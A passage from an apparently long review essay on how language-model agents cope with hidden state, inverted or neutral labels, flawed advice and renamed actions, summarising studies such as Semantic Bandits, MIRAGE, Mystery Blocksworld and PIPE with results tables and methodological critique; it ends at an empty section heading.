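There is good evidence that the harness affects performance. In the Task-to-Quiz worlds, GLM-4.6 finished 61% of the tasks when it kept its full history, but only 39% with a memory system called Mem0. The other two memory systems also did worse than the full history for all three models tested. In the grid game, the model receives its current view, a short list of past actions and a log of notable events. It may reply only with an action, so it can't write itself a map for later. Some of its failures could well be failures of memory.

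That explanation is much less convincing for the query games, where successful agents needed only 7 to 14 turns on average. Fan and colleagues also tested the effect of extra text directly. They started some games with the full record of a different, finished game in the context, and none of the four models did worse. Inserting meaningless text into the current game lowered success by one to six points.

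A single correction hurt performance more. The program answered the agent's second question falsely and admitted the error on the next turn. This added very little text, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 74% to 58% and GPT-5.4 from 49% to 37%. Both the false answer and the correction were still in the record, so the agents had the information they needed. They probably failed to undo conclusions they had already drawn from the false answer.

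Shortening the record doesn't solve the problem either. In *ABBEL* (2025), the model writes a summary of its current belief after each step and acts on that summary alone. By step 20, the summaries averaged 21% to 52% of the length of the full history, depending on the model. Agents generally did worse with the summaries than with the full history, and the gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correct belief would include everything that matters, so the summaries were probably wrong or incomplete.

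A more direct test is to compute the belief outside the model. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, did this for household tasks in which the agent must find objects in cupboards and drawers. Their software starts by giving every place an object could be the same probability. Once the agent has searched a place, the software sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest. The agent can query the software about where an object might be. Access to these beliefs improved performance without any change to the model.

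The agent could work out most of this information from its history, since it amounts to a list of places not yet searched. The improvement therefore suggests that the models don't reliably do this themselves. But Kumar and colleagues also built in knowledge of where the game can place each object, which isn't in the history, so some of the improvement may come from that.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Memory* that keeping more history is different from knowing the current state. For example, an agent's notes might list a microwave as both open and closed. Their system has the model maintain an explicit estimate of the world's state, checks that estimate for contradictions, and steps in when the agent stops making progress. It beat the strongest competing method on all four benchmarks, by as much as 23% (relative) on household tasks. Because the system also helps stuck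 agents recover, the gain can't all be credited to better state estimates.

The simplest test uses a classic puzzle in which memory hardly matters. A tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After a single reading, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average, so it is better to listen again. If the second reading agrees with the first, the probability that they are correct is 97%, and opening the door that seems safe gains 6.7 points on average.

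Chattopadhayay and Halder ran 40 games with GPT-4o under each of three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the latest observation. In the second, it also kept a written belief of its own. In both, it opened a door on its first turn in every game and chose correctly 80% of the time. In the third, software computed the exact probabilities and showed them to the model, which listened 1.45 times per game on average and chose correctly 95% of the time.

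The agents without the computed probabilities failed to see that they didn't yet know enough. They can't have run out of context, because they acted before there was anything to remember. Still, the difference is only 38 correct games against 32, and Chattopadhayay and Halder call their results suggestive. On a larger puzzle about attacking a computer network, the results of the three conditions were too close to tell apart. Chattopadhayay and Halder also planned to test an agent that keeps its complete history, which would have compared memory with inference more directly, but they didn't have the budget.

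## Descriptions that say the opposite of the rules

In the tiger puzzle, GPT-4o opened a door before it had enough evidence, even though its instructions contained nothing false. In an inverted world, the agent starts with a false expectation and has to collect enough evidence to overcome it before it can act well.

### What a designer can invert

A designer can invert almost any part of what the agent reads, as long as something else stays accurate and can reveal the inversion. The examples in the table use the cabin and the grid of grass and fire.

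| Inverted part | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Object names | The flask labelled "poison" heals | The health reading |
| Displayed numbers | The gauge shows 100 minus the player's health | Whether the door opens |
| Map symbols | The mark for grass appears on deadly squares | Whether the player survives the step |
| Legend | The map's key lists the deadly symbol as safe | Whether the player survives the step |
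| Controls | "Go east" moves the player west | The next view of the map |
| Advice | A note on the wall recommends the poison | The health reading |

Inverting a displayed number, unlike inverting names, can defeat the purpose of the test. The agent uses such numbers to judge its own actions, so the inversion can penalise reliance on feedback rather than reliance on the agent's prior. Suppose the flasks have their proper names but the gauge is reversed, so it shows 60 when the player has 40 health. The testing program, which switches flasks whenever the reading drops, sips water, and the gauge falls to 40. It switches to poison, and the gauge climbs to 60 and then 80. It tries the door with 20 health left, and the door stays shut. A program set to drink water twice regardless of the reading would have got out.

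Designers also choose how much to tell the agent. They can state the inverted rule, warn that appearances may mislead (as in the instructions for Deceptive Grid World), or say nothing. They can also flip one part of an existing world, as Zhang and colleagues did with the display of three AutoEnv worlds, or write a new world around the inversion.

### When the agent already knows the rule

An agent in an inverted world has to discover the inversion and then keep acting on it. Experiments that tell the agent the rule measure only how well it keeps acting on the inversion.

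*Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the puzzle game Baba Is You, where the rules are spelled out in word blocks on the board. "WALL IS STOP" makes walls solid, and the player can push the blocks to write new rules. The researchers generated 45 levels whose rules match ordinary meanings and 45 paired levels whose rules contradict them. In the contradictory levels, lava may be safe, or "WALL IS YOU" may put the player in control of the walls.

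Gemini 3 Pro solved 62% of the ordinary levels and 13% of the contradictory ones when it chose moves directly. When it instead wrote a program to play each level, it solved 71% and 31%. People who had watched a tutorial video solved 96% and 82%. People also did worse on the contradictory levels, so these may be somewhat harder as puzzles, but that would hardly explain a drop as large as Gemini's.

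Xu and colleagues argue that larger models rely more on the ordinary meanings of words. Their evidence comes from a separate test, which compares the probabilities a model gives to a word that fits the stated rule and a word that fits the usual meaning. Results from actual play don't show the same trend. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 solved 7% of the contradictory levels, and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 2%. When the models reasoned in writing first, they solved 20% and 7%, respectively.

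In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did something similar with computer programs. They gave models a program and the complete formal rules of its language, in which the meanings of common operators were swapped, so that "+" subtracts and "−" adds. The models had to predict the final value of every variable. The researchers wrote the rules in two notations, and the table shows accuracy on 162 short programs for each notation.

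| Model | Ordinary meanings | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% / 100% | 41% / 63% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% / 100% | 79% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 99% | 97% / 98% |

For most of the models, swapping familiar operators hurt performance far more than replacing them with unfamiliar symbols, so the old meanings were interfering. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems unaffected in this table, but on much longer programs generated by software, its accuracy fell from 69% to 26% in one notation and to 39% in the other. A model that can apply a swapped rule a few times may still make mistakes over hundreds of applications. Likewise, an agent could learn that poison heals and still choose the water fifty steps later.

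### Reversed games and flipped labels

The comparison between misleading and missing cues is older than language-model agents. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. They told players to finish as quickly as possible but didn't explain the goal. In one variant, plain coloured blocks replaced the objects. In another, the pictures suggested the opposite of the truth, with coins and ice cream marking the dangers, fire marking the ladders, and the key and door looking like spikes and enemies. A different group of 120 people played each version.

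| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Reversed pictures | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |

Players took 2.5 minutes longer with plain blocks than with helpful pictures, and another 1.8 minutes longer with misleading pictures. Without the plain-block version, readers could have attributed the whole 4.3-minute difference to false expectations.

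The altered pictures might also have been harder to read. Dubey and colleagues tested this with a reinforcement-learning program that had no knowledge of what spikes or keys are. It finished a smaller version of the game about as fast with plain blocks as with the original pictures, so readability was probably not what slowed people down. Dubey and colleagues didn't run the same check on the reversed pictures.

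Reversing the arrow keys was less harmful, with an average time of about 3 minutes. A single key press reveals that the controls are reversed, but a player may have to touch a coin and die to learn that coins are deadly.

For language models, the closest early equivalent is a prompt with flipped labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) asked models to classify short texts, for example as positive or negative reviews. Each prompt began with 16 examples of each class, and in the flipped condition every example's label was wrong. They still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the flip perfectly would get 0%, and one that ignored it would do as well as before. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped examples about three-quarters of the time. Small models mostly kept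 to the labels' ordinary meanings. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions of PaLM with extra training to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) later reported that models usually do significantly worse with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Eight flipped examples reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of reviews from just over 90% to 47% and 48%. That is close to guessing, so the examples disrupted the model's use of the labels' ordinary meanings, but it did not learn the opposite ones.

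Krishna Kumar also reports that the models' "semantic override rate" was exactly zero, but this is uninformative because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which no answer can do.

The prompts in that experiment also asked for the sentiment of the review, an instruction that conflicts with the flipped examples. A model that ignored the examples might reasonably have taken them for mistakes. In a game, the reward determines which interpretation is correct, but the agent also has to find its own examples, whereas these prompts supplied them.

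### How much evidence a wrong prior costs

The belief update from the section on hidden state applies here too, with the meaning of the words as the hidden fact. When there are only two possibilities, it is simplest to write it with odds:

new odds of inversion = old odds × P(observation | inverted) ÷ P(observation | ordinary)

Suppose that an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the ordinary meaning, and that each informative observation is four times as probable if the meaning is inverted.

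| Informative observations | Odds, ordinary to inverted | Probability of inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 25 to 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 6.2 to 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 1.5 to 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 1 to 2.6 | 72% |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 91% |
| 7 | 1 to 165 | 99% |

The misled agent needs four observations to consider the inversion more likely than the ordinary meaning, and seven to become as sure of the inversion as it originally was of the ordinary meaning. An agent with no initial expectation would be 80% sure of the inversion after one observation.

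Many steps in a game, such as walking down an empty corridor, provide no evidence about whether the description is true. If one step in three is informative, the agent needs about 12 steps on average to collect four informative observations. It has only a 44% chance of collecting that many in a ten-step episode. A short episode can therefore end before even a perfect reasoner has enough evidence to reject the description.

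Evidence can also be much stronger than 4 to 1. In the cabin, losing 20 health after a sip of "water" is almost conclusive, because nothing else in the game could have caused the loss.

The calculation assumes that informative observations keep arriving, but the agent's choices determine whether they do. Imagine three options called "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward", with the names of the best and worst swapped. The agent picks "Highest Reward" and gets 25 points. It doesn't know what the other options pay, so 25 might well be the best on offer. If it picks the same option again and gets 25 again, that result is equally probable whether or not the names are swapped. The agent's odds therefore stay the same, and it can keep picking this option indefinitely without learning anything about the names.

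Such an agent may be reasoning well. Suppose it has nine turns left and believes there is a 1% chance that the names are swapped, in which case "Lowest Reward" would give 50 points more per turn. The expected gain from trying that option is 4.5 points. If the agent expects the option to give ten points less when the names are accurate, the expected loss is 9.9 points. Given its beliefs, the agent is right to keep its current option, so it never finds out that they are false.

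Dubey and colleagues saw people make the same mistake. They built a simple game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in empty space. The 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

### Choosing between misleading names

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested language models in almost exactly this situation in *Semantic Bandits*. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards the player doesn't know. To do well, the player has to divide its turns between exploring (trying options to learn about their rewards) and exploiting (choosing the option with the best rewards so far).

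In the main experiment, the agent had ten turns to choose among three options worth 75, 50 and 25 points. The rewards didn't vary from turn to turn, although the prompt described them as random draws around a fixed average. Before each choice, the agent saw how often it had picked each option and that option's average reward so far.

The researchers used four kinds of names:

- **Ranks**, such as "Highest Reward" and "Lowest Reward".
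- **Words of praise or disgust**, such as "phenomenal" and "repulsive".
- **Descriptions that call on general knowledge**, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer's fields, or garments that do or don't suit the weather.
- **Random strings**, such as "f4tjo5".

With helpful names, the best-sounding option gave the highest reward. For the misleading names, the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst options and changed nothing else. They repeated the experiment with the options presented as a plain bandit problem, as fields to plant, and as clothes to recommend to a customer.

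They measured regret, which is the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. Dividing by the largest possible loss gives a number from 0 to 1:

normalised regret = Σₜ (μ_best − μₜ) ÷ [T × (μ_best − μ_worst)]

Here μₜ is the average reward of the option chosen on turn t, and T is the number of turns. With ten turns and a gap of 50 points between the best and worst options, the largest possible loss is 500.

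For comparison, the researchers ran UCB1, a standard algorithm that sees only the rewards, not the names. It tries every option once, then chooses the one with the highest average reward plus a bonus for options it has seldom tried. Trying each option once loses 0, 25 and 50 points, a total of 75 out of 500. UCB1 lost no more than that, so its regret was 0.15. An agent that picked one option at random and stayed with it would have an average regret of 0.5.

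| Names | Model | Helpful | Misleading | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks, plain bandit | Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Ranks, plain bandit | OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Ranks, plain bandit | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Garments, clothing | Qwen3-32B | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Garments, clothing | OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Garments, clothing | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

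With helpful rank names, Qwen achieved a perfect regret of 0.00 without trying a second option in any run. It beat UCB1 because UCB1 incurs regret while finding out which option is best. Someone who saw only Qwen's score could easily conclude that it is excellent at learning from reward.

With misleading names, Qwen tried 1.7 of the three options on average, and its regret rose to 0.79. Misleading names did much more harm than helpful names had done good, because they can keep an agent on the worst option for the whole game, and the most a helpful name can do is spare it the small loss from exploring.

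When the options had random strings as names, Qwen and Gemini explored about as well as UCB1, but OLMo did not. Its regret of 0.47 in the clothing scenario was close to that of an agent that picks one option at random and keeps choosing it, so misleading names were only part of its problem. It still did worse with misleading rank names, choosing the worst option on every turn of every run in that scenario.

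Gemini mostly ignored words of praise and disgust, but the clothing scenario misled it. In one run, the customer lived in a cold climate. A flannel shirt had earned 25 points and a midweight T-shirt 50. The tank top, which Gemini never tried, would have earned 75. In its written reasoning, Gemini considered the value of exploring but rejected the tank top as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. On the next turn, it went back to the flannel shirt, reasoning that the shirt's true average might be higher than its results suggested. Gemini's prior belief about cold-weather clothing kept it from trying the best option and led it to retry a poor one.

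Austin and colleagues treat any influence of the names as a departure from choosing by reward. This seems too strict, because the agent can't know at the start that the names are unreliable in the experiment. Grassland usually yields more than desert, and a name like "Highest Reward" is practically a statement of the rules. High regret shows that the agent trusted the names without checking them, but it might still have used evidence once it had some.

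### Warnings, instructions and negative rewards

Austin and colleagues also changed the prompt, which helps distinguish between those explanations. In one version, they warned the agent that action names "may be misleading and are not guaranteed to correlate with reward". In another, they added "Make sure to explore". Regret in the table is measured on the same scale as before.

| Names and model | No warning | Warning | Warning and instruction |
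|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading ranks, plain bandit, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Helpful ranks, plain bandit, Qwen | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Misleading ranks, clothing, OLMo | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Misleading garments, clothing, Gemini | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Misleading field names, farm, Qwen | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The instruction to explore reduced OLMo's regret to 0.25, not far from UCB1's. Without it, OLMo had chosen the worst option every time. OLMo could evidently use the rewards of all three options once it had seen them, so its main failure had been not trying the others.

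As in Deceptive Grid World, a good result after such an instruction is little evidence of whether the agent would explore on its own. Austin and colleagues didn't test the instruction without the warning, so the separate effects of the two aren't fully clear.

The warning alone usually helped when names were misleading and hurt somewhat when they were helpful, because agents used turns to check names they could have trusted. But it barely changed OLMo's results in the clothing scenario, and Qwen did worse with it in the farm scenario. Gemini did better with the warning alone than with the added instruction, which seems to have made it keep testing options after it had found the best one.

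Most surprisingly, subtracting 100 from every reward lowered regret in the plain bandit with misleading rank names. Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17, OLMo's from 0.79 to 0.28 and Gemini's from 0.27 to 0.18. The options now gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75, but the gaps between them stayed the same, and regret depends only on those gaps.

A reward of 25 could be the best available, but −75 looks bad even to an agent that has tried nothing else, so a single such result can count as evidence against the name. Austin and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining what rewards normally look like and explore when a result falls short. If so, the improvement came partly from a prior about rewards that counteracted the agents' prior about names. An experimenter who used only negative rewards would have seriously underestimated how much misleading names influence agents.

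To separate the effect of the reward's sign from that of its size, the researchers forced the agent's first choice and gave it a reward between −2 and 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch options on the next turn when the reward was negative. Gemini showed this effect only with garment names. The size of the reward had no consistent effect.

The largest differences in *Semantic Bandits* are convincing, but the smaller ones are not. Each condition had only ten runs, and Austin and colleagues say that firm statistical claims would need more. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between Qwen's 0.00 and 0.79, but two bad runs out of ten could produce the gap between Gemini's 0.13 and 0.27.

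The comparison between models is also uneven, because Qwen and OLMo had to keep their reasoning to 150 tokens, or about a hundred words, while Gemini had no limit. This difference may partly explain Gemini's resistance to misleading names. That resistance was also weaker when there were more options. In the plain bandit with five options and misleading rank names, Gemini tried fewer than three of the options on average, and its regret rose to 0.60.

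Qwen's regret with misleading rank names also depended on the harness, rising from 0.79 to 1.00 when the model saw a full list of its past choices and rewards, not just the averages. None of the three models was a leading one in 2026, so stronger models may check names more readily.

### When the advice is wrong

An agent has to use the names of its options to choose between them, but it can ignore advice. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIRAGE, a benchmark in which the agent always gets a true statement of its goal but sometimes a flawed guide to reaching it. The tasks include finding a destination on a map, cooking, fighting through a dungeon and using websites. Every task can be solved despite the flaws.

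The guide may leave out a step, contain a false detail, describe the steps too vaguely, or be out of date. In the navigation task, for example, a guide written for summer mentions green firs and red bushes, but the agent arrives in winter and finds them covered in snow. These flaws are milder than a full inversion because most of the guide is usually still true.

Fu and colleagues also tested agents with no guide, which shows whether flawed advice is better than none. The table gives success rates for people and for two of the five models, each tested on 100 tasks per condition.

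| Task | Player | Correct guide | False detail | Out of date | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | GPT-4.1 mini | 85% | 72% | 65% | 30% |
| Navigation | GPT-4o mini | 63% | 19% | 24% | 32% |
| Navigation | People | 96% | 72% | 78% | 44% |
| Dungeon | GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 12% | 42% | 16% |
| Dungeon | GPT-4o mini | 46% | 16% | 15% | 10% |
| Dungeon | People | 61% | 44% | 78% | 33% |

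In navigation, GPT-4.1 mini did far better with a flawed guide than without one, while GPT-4o mini did worse. The guide's errors were small miscounts of squares or turnings, and it also mentioned landmarks that an attentive agent could use to correct them. GPT-4.1 mini apparently kept the useful parts, and GPT-4o mini followed the guide off course.

False details hurt performance much more in the dungeon, where the guide gave a recipe that didn't produce a working weapon. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 12% of the time with the false recipe and 16% with no guide, so one wrong detail cancelled the benefit of everything else in the guide. An agent that discovers the recipe is wrong still has to find the right one, whereas it can fully correct a swap of "Highest" and "Lowest" by translating the names back.

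People did better in the dungeon with an outdated guide (78%) than with a correct one (61%). Fu and colleagues suggest that flaws in the guide may make people more attentive, but only five people took part, and they played only a subset of the tasks. Chance or practice could easily explain the difference.

Warnings were less useful here than in the bandit experiments. Fu and colleagues told some agents what kind of flaw to expect and showed them an example of recovering from it. When stored ingredients could go missing in the cooking task, the warning raised success from 48% to 60%. When the navigation guide gave the wrong number of squares, the warning lowered success from 22% to 16%. It also lowered success from 65% to 58% when the cooking guide was correct, as agents began to doubt accurate instructions. A warned agent in a three-option bandit can simply try another option, whereas one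 on a map knows that the directions may be wrong but not which way to go.

Agents sometimes kept following the guide even after seeing clear evidence against it. In one cooking task, the guide told the agent to harvest its crops at the farm. The agent went there and found that the corn wasn't ripe. It then went to the store, where corn was in stock, but refused to buy any because, according to the guide, the corn should come from the farm.

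## Taking familiar words away instead of inverting them

Neutral labels, which are names with no useful ordinary meaning, serve the same purpose in tests of wording as the no-guide condition did in tests of advice. Both neutral and inverted labels remove the help that the right word would have given, but inverted labels also point to the wrong answer.

### Two falls in score

If the designer of the cabin game relabels the flasks "blick" and "dax", the fixed program and the testing program both have to pick their first flask at random, but only the testing program can switch afterwards.

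| Labels | Fixed program gets out | Sips the testing program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100% | 2 |
| Neutral | 50% | 3 on average |
| Inverted | 0% | 4 |

The fixed program loses 50 points when the helpful words disappear and another 50 when false ones replace them. The neutral version lets us measure the two losses separately, as the plain blocks did in the game by Dubey and colleagues.

The sizes of the two drops in success rate depend on the environment. If the cabin had ten flasks and only one healed, the fixed program would escape 10% of the time with neutral labels and still never with inverted ones. Its success rate would fall by 90 percentage points when neutral labels replaced familiar ones, and by only 10 more when the labels were inverted, although the program would rely on labels as much as before.

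Neutral labels can be harder than inverted ones. An agent that discovers one swapped word may guess that the others are swapped too and translate them all back, but it has to learn each invented word separately. Random strings are also awkward to copy and easy to confuse, which may partly explain why OLMo did poorly with them in the bandit experiments.

### Hashed games and a disguised puzzle

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tried this before language-model agents were common. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, they trained reinforcement-learning agents on classic text adventures with the text replaced by hashes, which are codes computed from the text. The same sentence always produced the same code, but two nearly identical sentences produced unrelated codes. The agents could still reach high scores.

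These agents played the same games many times, so they could learn which code to choose after which other code without understanding either. The result is good evidence that an agent can score high in such a game without understanding the text. It is weaker evidence of how much meaning helps, because hashing removes the overlap between commands as well as their meaning. "Take lamp" and "take sword" share a word, which could help an agent apply what it learned about one command to the other, but their hashes have nothing in common.

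Mystery Blocksworld disguises a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. Picking up a block becomes "attack", for example, and putting one down becomes "succumb". The model receives the complete rules in the new vocabulary and has to write a plan. In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones. When they used random strings instead of misleading words, it solved 37%.

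o1-preview did better with "attack" and "succumb", which suggest a fight, than with strings that suggest nothing. The model is two years old, so its scores show how renaming affected an older model and don't set a limit on current ones. Because the puzzle includes every rule, it tests planning from a description and involves no learning from experience.

### Invented words in a household

Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Rably, Inat Aphone*, made agents work out some of the vocabulary by acting. In their text game, the player walks through a house and delivers three objects to the right places within 50 turns. The researchers then replaced some of the words with invented ones, at three levels:

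- **Easy.** The game renames three things and one action, and explains the action: to "aphon" is to place something somewhere.
- **Medium.** It renames nine things and three actions, and lists the new verbs without explaining them.
- **Hard.** It renames every object, room, property and action. The player has to change the state of objects, for example by making a "diale" become "exper".

The table gives the share of games won, with 16 games in each cell. A single game is therefore worth about six points.

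| Model | Ordinary words, easy | Ordinary words, hard | Invented words, easy | Invented words, medium | Invented words, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| o3-mini | 75% | 88% | 88% | 44% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 44% | 81% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63% | 31% | 69% | 38% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 56% | 44% | 25% | 0% |

Claude won more games with invented words than with ordinary ones, so it could evidently learn a small vocabulary from feedback. One person with a background in computational linguistics won every game they played, five of each kind. DeepSeek-V3 did worse at each level and won no games once all the words were new.

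The levels also differ in more than vocabulary. The hard games have only four rooms in a row, hide no objects in containers, and replace deliveries with a different task. Jordan and colleagues attribute some of the high scores there to the simpler situation, which probably explains why o3-mini recovered from 44% to 88% even though the vocabulary became stranger. Between easy and medium, the researchers both added more invented words and removed the explanation, so the fall in scores can't be attributed to either change alone.

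At the medium level, o3-mini won all but nine of its games. Those nine ended because it ran out of turns or sent a command in the wrong format. In one of them, the feedback gave it enough information to learn that "aling" meant take, "vater" open and "nogia" close, but it later misused the verbs and had reached only one of its three goals when the turns ran out. As with the swapped operators in programs, learning a meaning did not ensure that it was applied reliably.

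### Renamed actions

An agent may depend on familiar words because of their ordinary meaning, or because it saw those exact words while training for the benchmark. Developers often fine-tune a model on records of a stronger model doing the same kind of task. The fine-tuned model might learn what each action does, or only which string usually comes next.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, introduced PIPE, a method for separating these possibilities. PIPE renames an environment's actions without changing the task. One version uses synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other uses meaningless tokens, such as "z1" and "z2". Software translates the agent's commands back to the original names before the environment receives them, and rejects any command in which the agent uses the original names itself.

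The agent still gets a description of what each action does, so it never has to try "z2" to find out. The renamed tasks therefore mainly test whether it reads and uses the new instructions.

The researchers applied PIPE to 16 environments. The table shows scores out of 100, before and after fine-tuning, for three of them: household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

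| Environment and model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma 3 12B, before | 22.5 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 3 12B, after | 46.0 | 31.5 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld, Qwen3-8B, before | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| SciWorld, Qwen3-8B, after | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-8B, before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-8B, after | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

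Training doubled Gemma's score on household chores with the original names but halved it with meaningless ones. Before training, renaming had not lowered its score, so the renamed task was not simply harder. Qwen, however, kept nearly all its improvement in the shop with meaningless names. Training evidently taught some agents skills that still worked when the names changed, and Gu and colleagues suggest this is more likely when an environment has few actions and many training examples.

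Agents sometimes kept using an old word after being told its replacement. In one shopping task, the agent tried "click", the environment told it to use "press" instead, and the agent tried "click" again. On the science tasks, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B used an outdated name 13 times per task on average after the switch to synonyms, compared with 0.15 times before fine-tuning. The correction stated the answer, so the model had no hidden rule to infer.

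The habit can also arise without this kind of training. The untrained Gemma 3 4B made about seven outdated calls per task when writing database queries. The renamed item there was the "sql" label on a block of code, which would have appeared constantly in the model's pretraining data.

Gu and colleagues also measured the preference for old names directly. They let the agent use either the original name or its synonym, with the same effect, and counted its choices in each of K tasks:

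Interface Reliance = exp[(1/K) Σₖ log((old uses in task k + 1) ÷ (new uses in task k + 1))]

A value of 1 means no overall preference, and 3 means that the agent used the old name about three times as often as the new one on a typical task. The logarithm keeps one long task from dominating the average. If an agent uses the new name once in one task and the old name 20 times in another, the two ratios are 0.5 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but the formula gives 3.2. The researchers ran every task twice, with the order of the names reversed, in case agents favoured whichever came first.

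Fine-tuning raised Gemma 3 4B from 0.88 to 7.69 on the science tasks, which is consistent with its repeated use of outdated names. But the measure can be a poor match for the fall in score. The table shows AgentLM-70B, an older model that its developers had fine-tuned on AgentBench records.

| AgentBench task | Interface Reliance | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
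| ALFWorld | 9.91 | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| WebShop | 0.93 | 50 | 2 | 0 |

In the shop, the agent showed no preference between the old and new names when both worked, but it failed almost completely when the old ones were removed. Some of that failure may come from the renamed shop being harder in itself, since GPT-5 mini, an untrained comparison, fell from 36 to 1 there with meaningless tokens. In this version of ALFWorld, PIPE renamed the markers "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" that introduce each part of a reply, so the value of 9.91 reflects attachment to a format more than to the names of actions.

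### Labels and descriptions in a learned model of the world

In the experiments above, the agent's score combines what it learned with how well it acted. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* lets researchers examine the learning more directly, because its language model proposes rules as programs they can check. The method, Pinductor, then uses those programs to track the hidden state and plan.

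The researchers tested the model with four levels of description for each world, from none (L0) to full (L3). For a world called Lava, L1 was "10x10 grid with lava", and L3 added that a wall of lava had exactly one gap, whose position varied. The table shows average rewards at L0 and L3.

| World | No description (L0) | Full description (L3) |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | 0.384 | 0.582 |
| Unlock | 0.243 | 0.357 |
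| Four Rooms | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Lava | 0.000 | 0.594 |

The L0 averages come from only nine episodes per world, but the difference in Lava is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers describe L0 as free of every semantic cue. This seems too strong, because L0 removes the prose but the code template the model fills in still lists object types such as "lava", "key" and "goal".

A separate experiment replaced the names of objects and environments with less informative labels. Pinductor's rewards fell in every world. A rival method that has access to the hidden states during training was affected less, and in some worlds it did better with the abstract labels. The researchers suggest that the usual names may sometimes mislead a model. They had only ten runs per world, however, and acknowledge that part of the pattern may be noise.

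The new labels also didn't disguise the worlds very well. In 48 of 50 runs, the model's output mentioned MiniGrid, the public collection from which these worlds come. The model may not have used what it remembered about MiniGrid, but neutral words can't rule out help from pretraining if the shape of the data identifies the game.

In the block-stacking world, which the researchers built themselves, giving the code's classes generic names had no detectable effect. Replacing the description with a neutral sentence reduced the share of fully correct programs from 36% to 10%, although the 10% figure comes from only ten attempts. A designer who only renamed the classes could have concluded that words hardly mattered.

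A correct program didn't guarantee a good score either. In Four Rooms, the player has to find a goal while seeing only a three-by-three area. The model wrote 49 programs, each in a single attempt, and 40 of them matched the true rules in every possible situation. The table compares the average reward of those 40 programs with three other results.

| Player in Four Rooms | Reward |
|---|---|
| Sees the whole state and plans perfectly | 0.639 |
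| Full Pinductor method, with revision | 0.433 |
| Handwritten correct rules, with Pinductor's tracking and planning | 0.379 |
| Exact programs from a single attempt | 0.049 |

The researchers attribute the low reward of 0.049 to the agent's limited ability to track the hidden state and plan ahead. Those limits can't be the whole explanation, because the handwritten rules earned 0.379 with the same kind of software. The check for exactness covered transitions, rewards and observations, but not the program's guess about where the player and goal start. A bad guess could make the agent's belief about the hidden state wrong from the first move. This is an inference from how the researchers define "exact". Whatever the cause, someone who saw only the reward would have wrongly concluded that the model hadn't learned the rules.

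### The same choices in a different story

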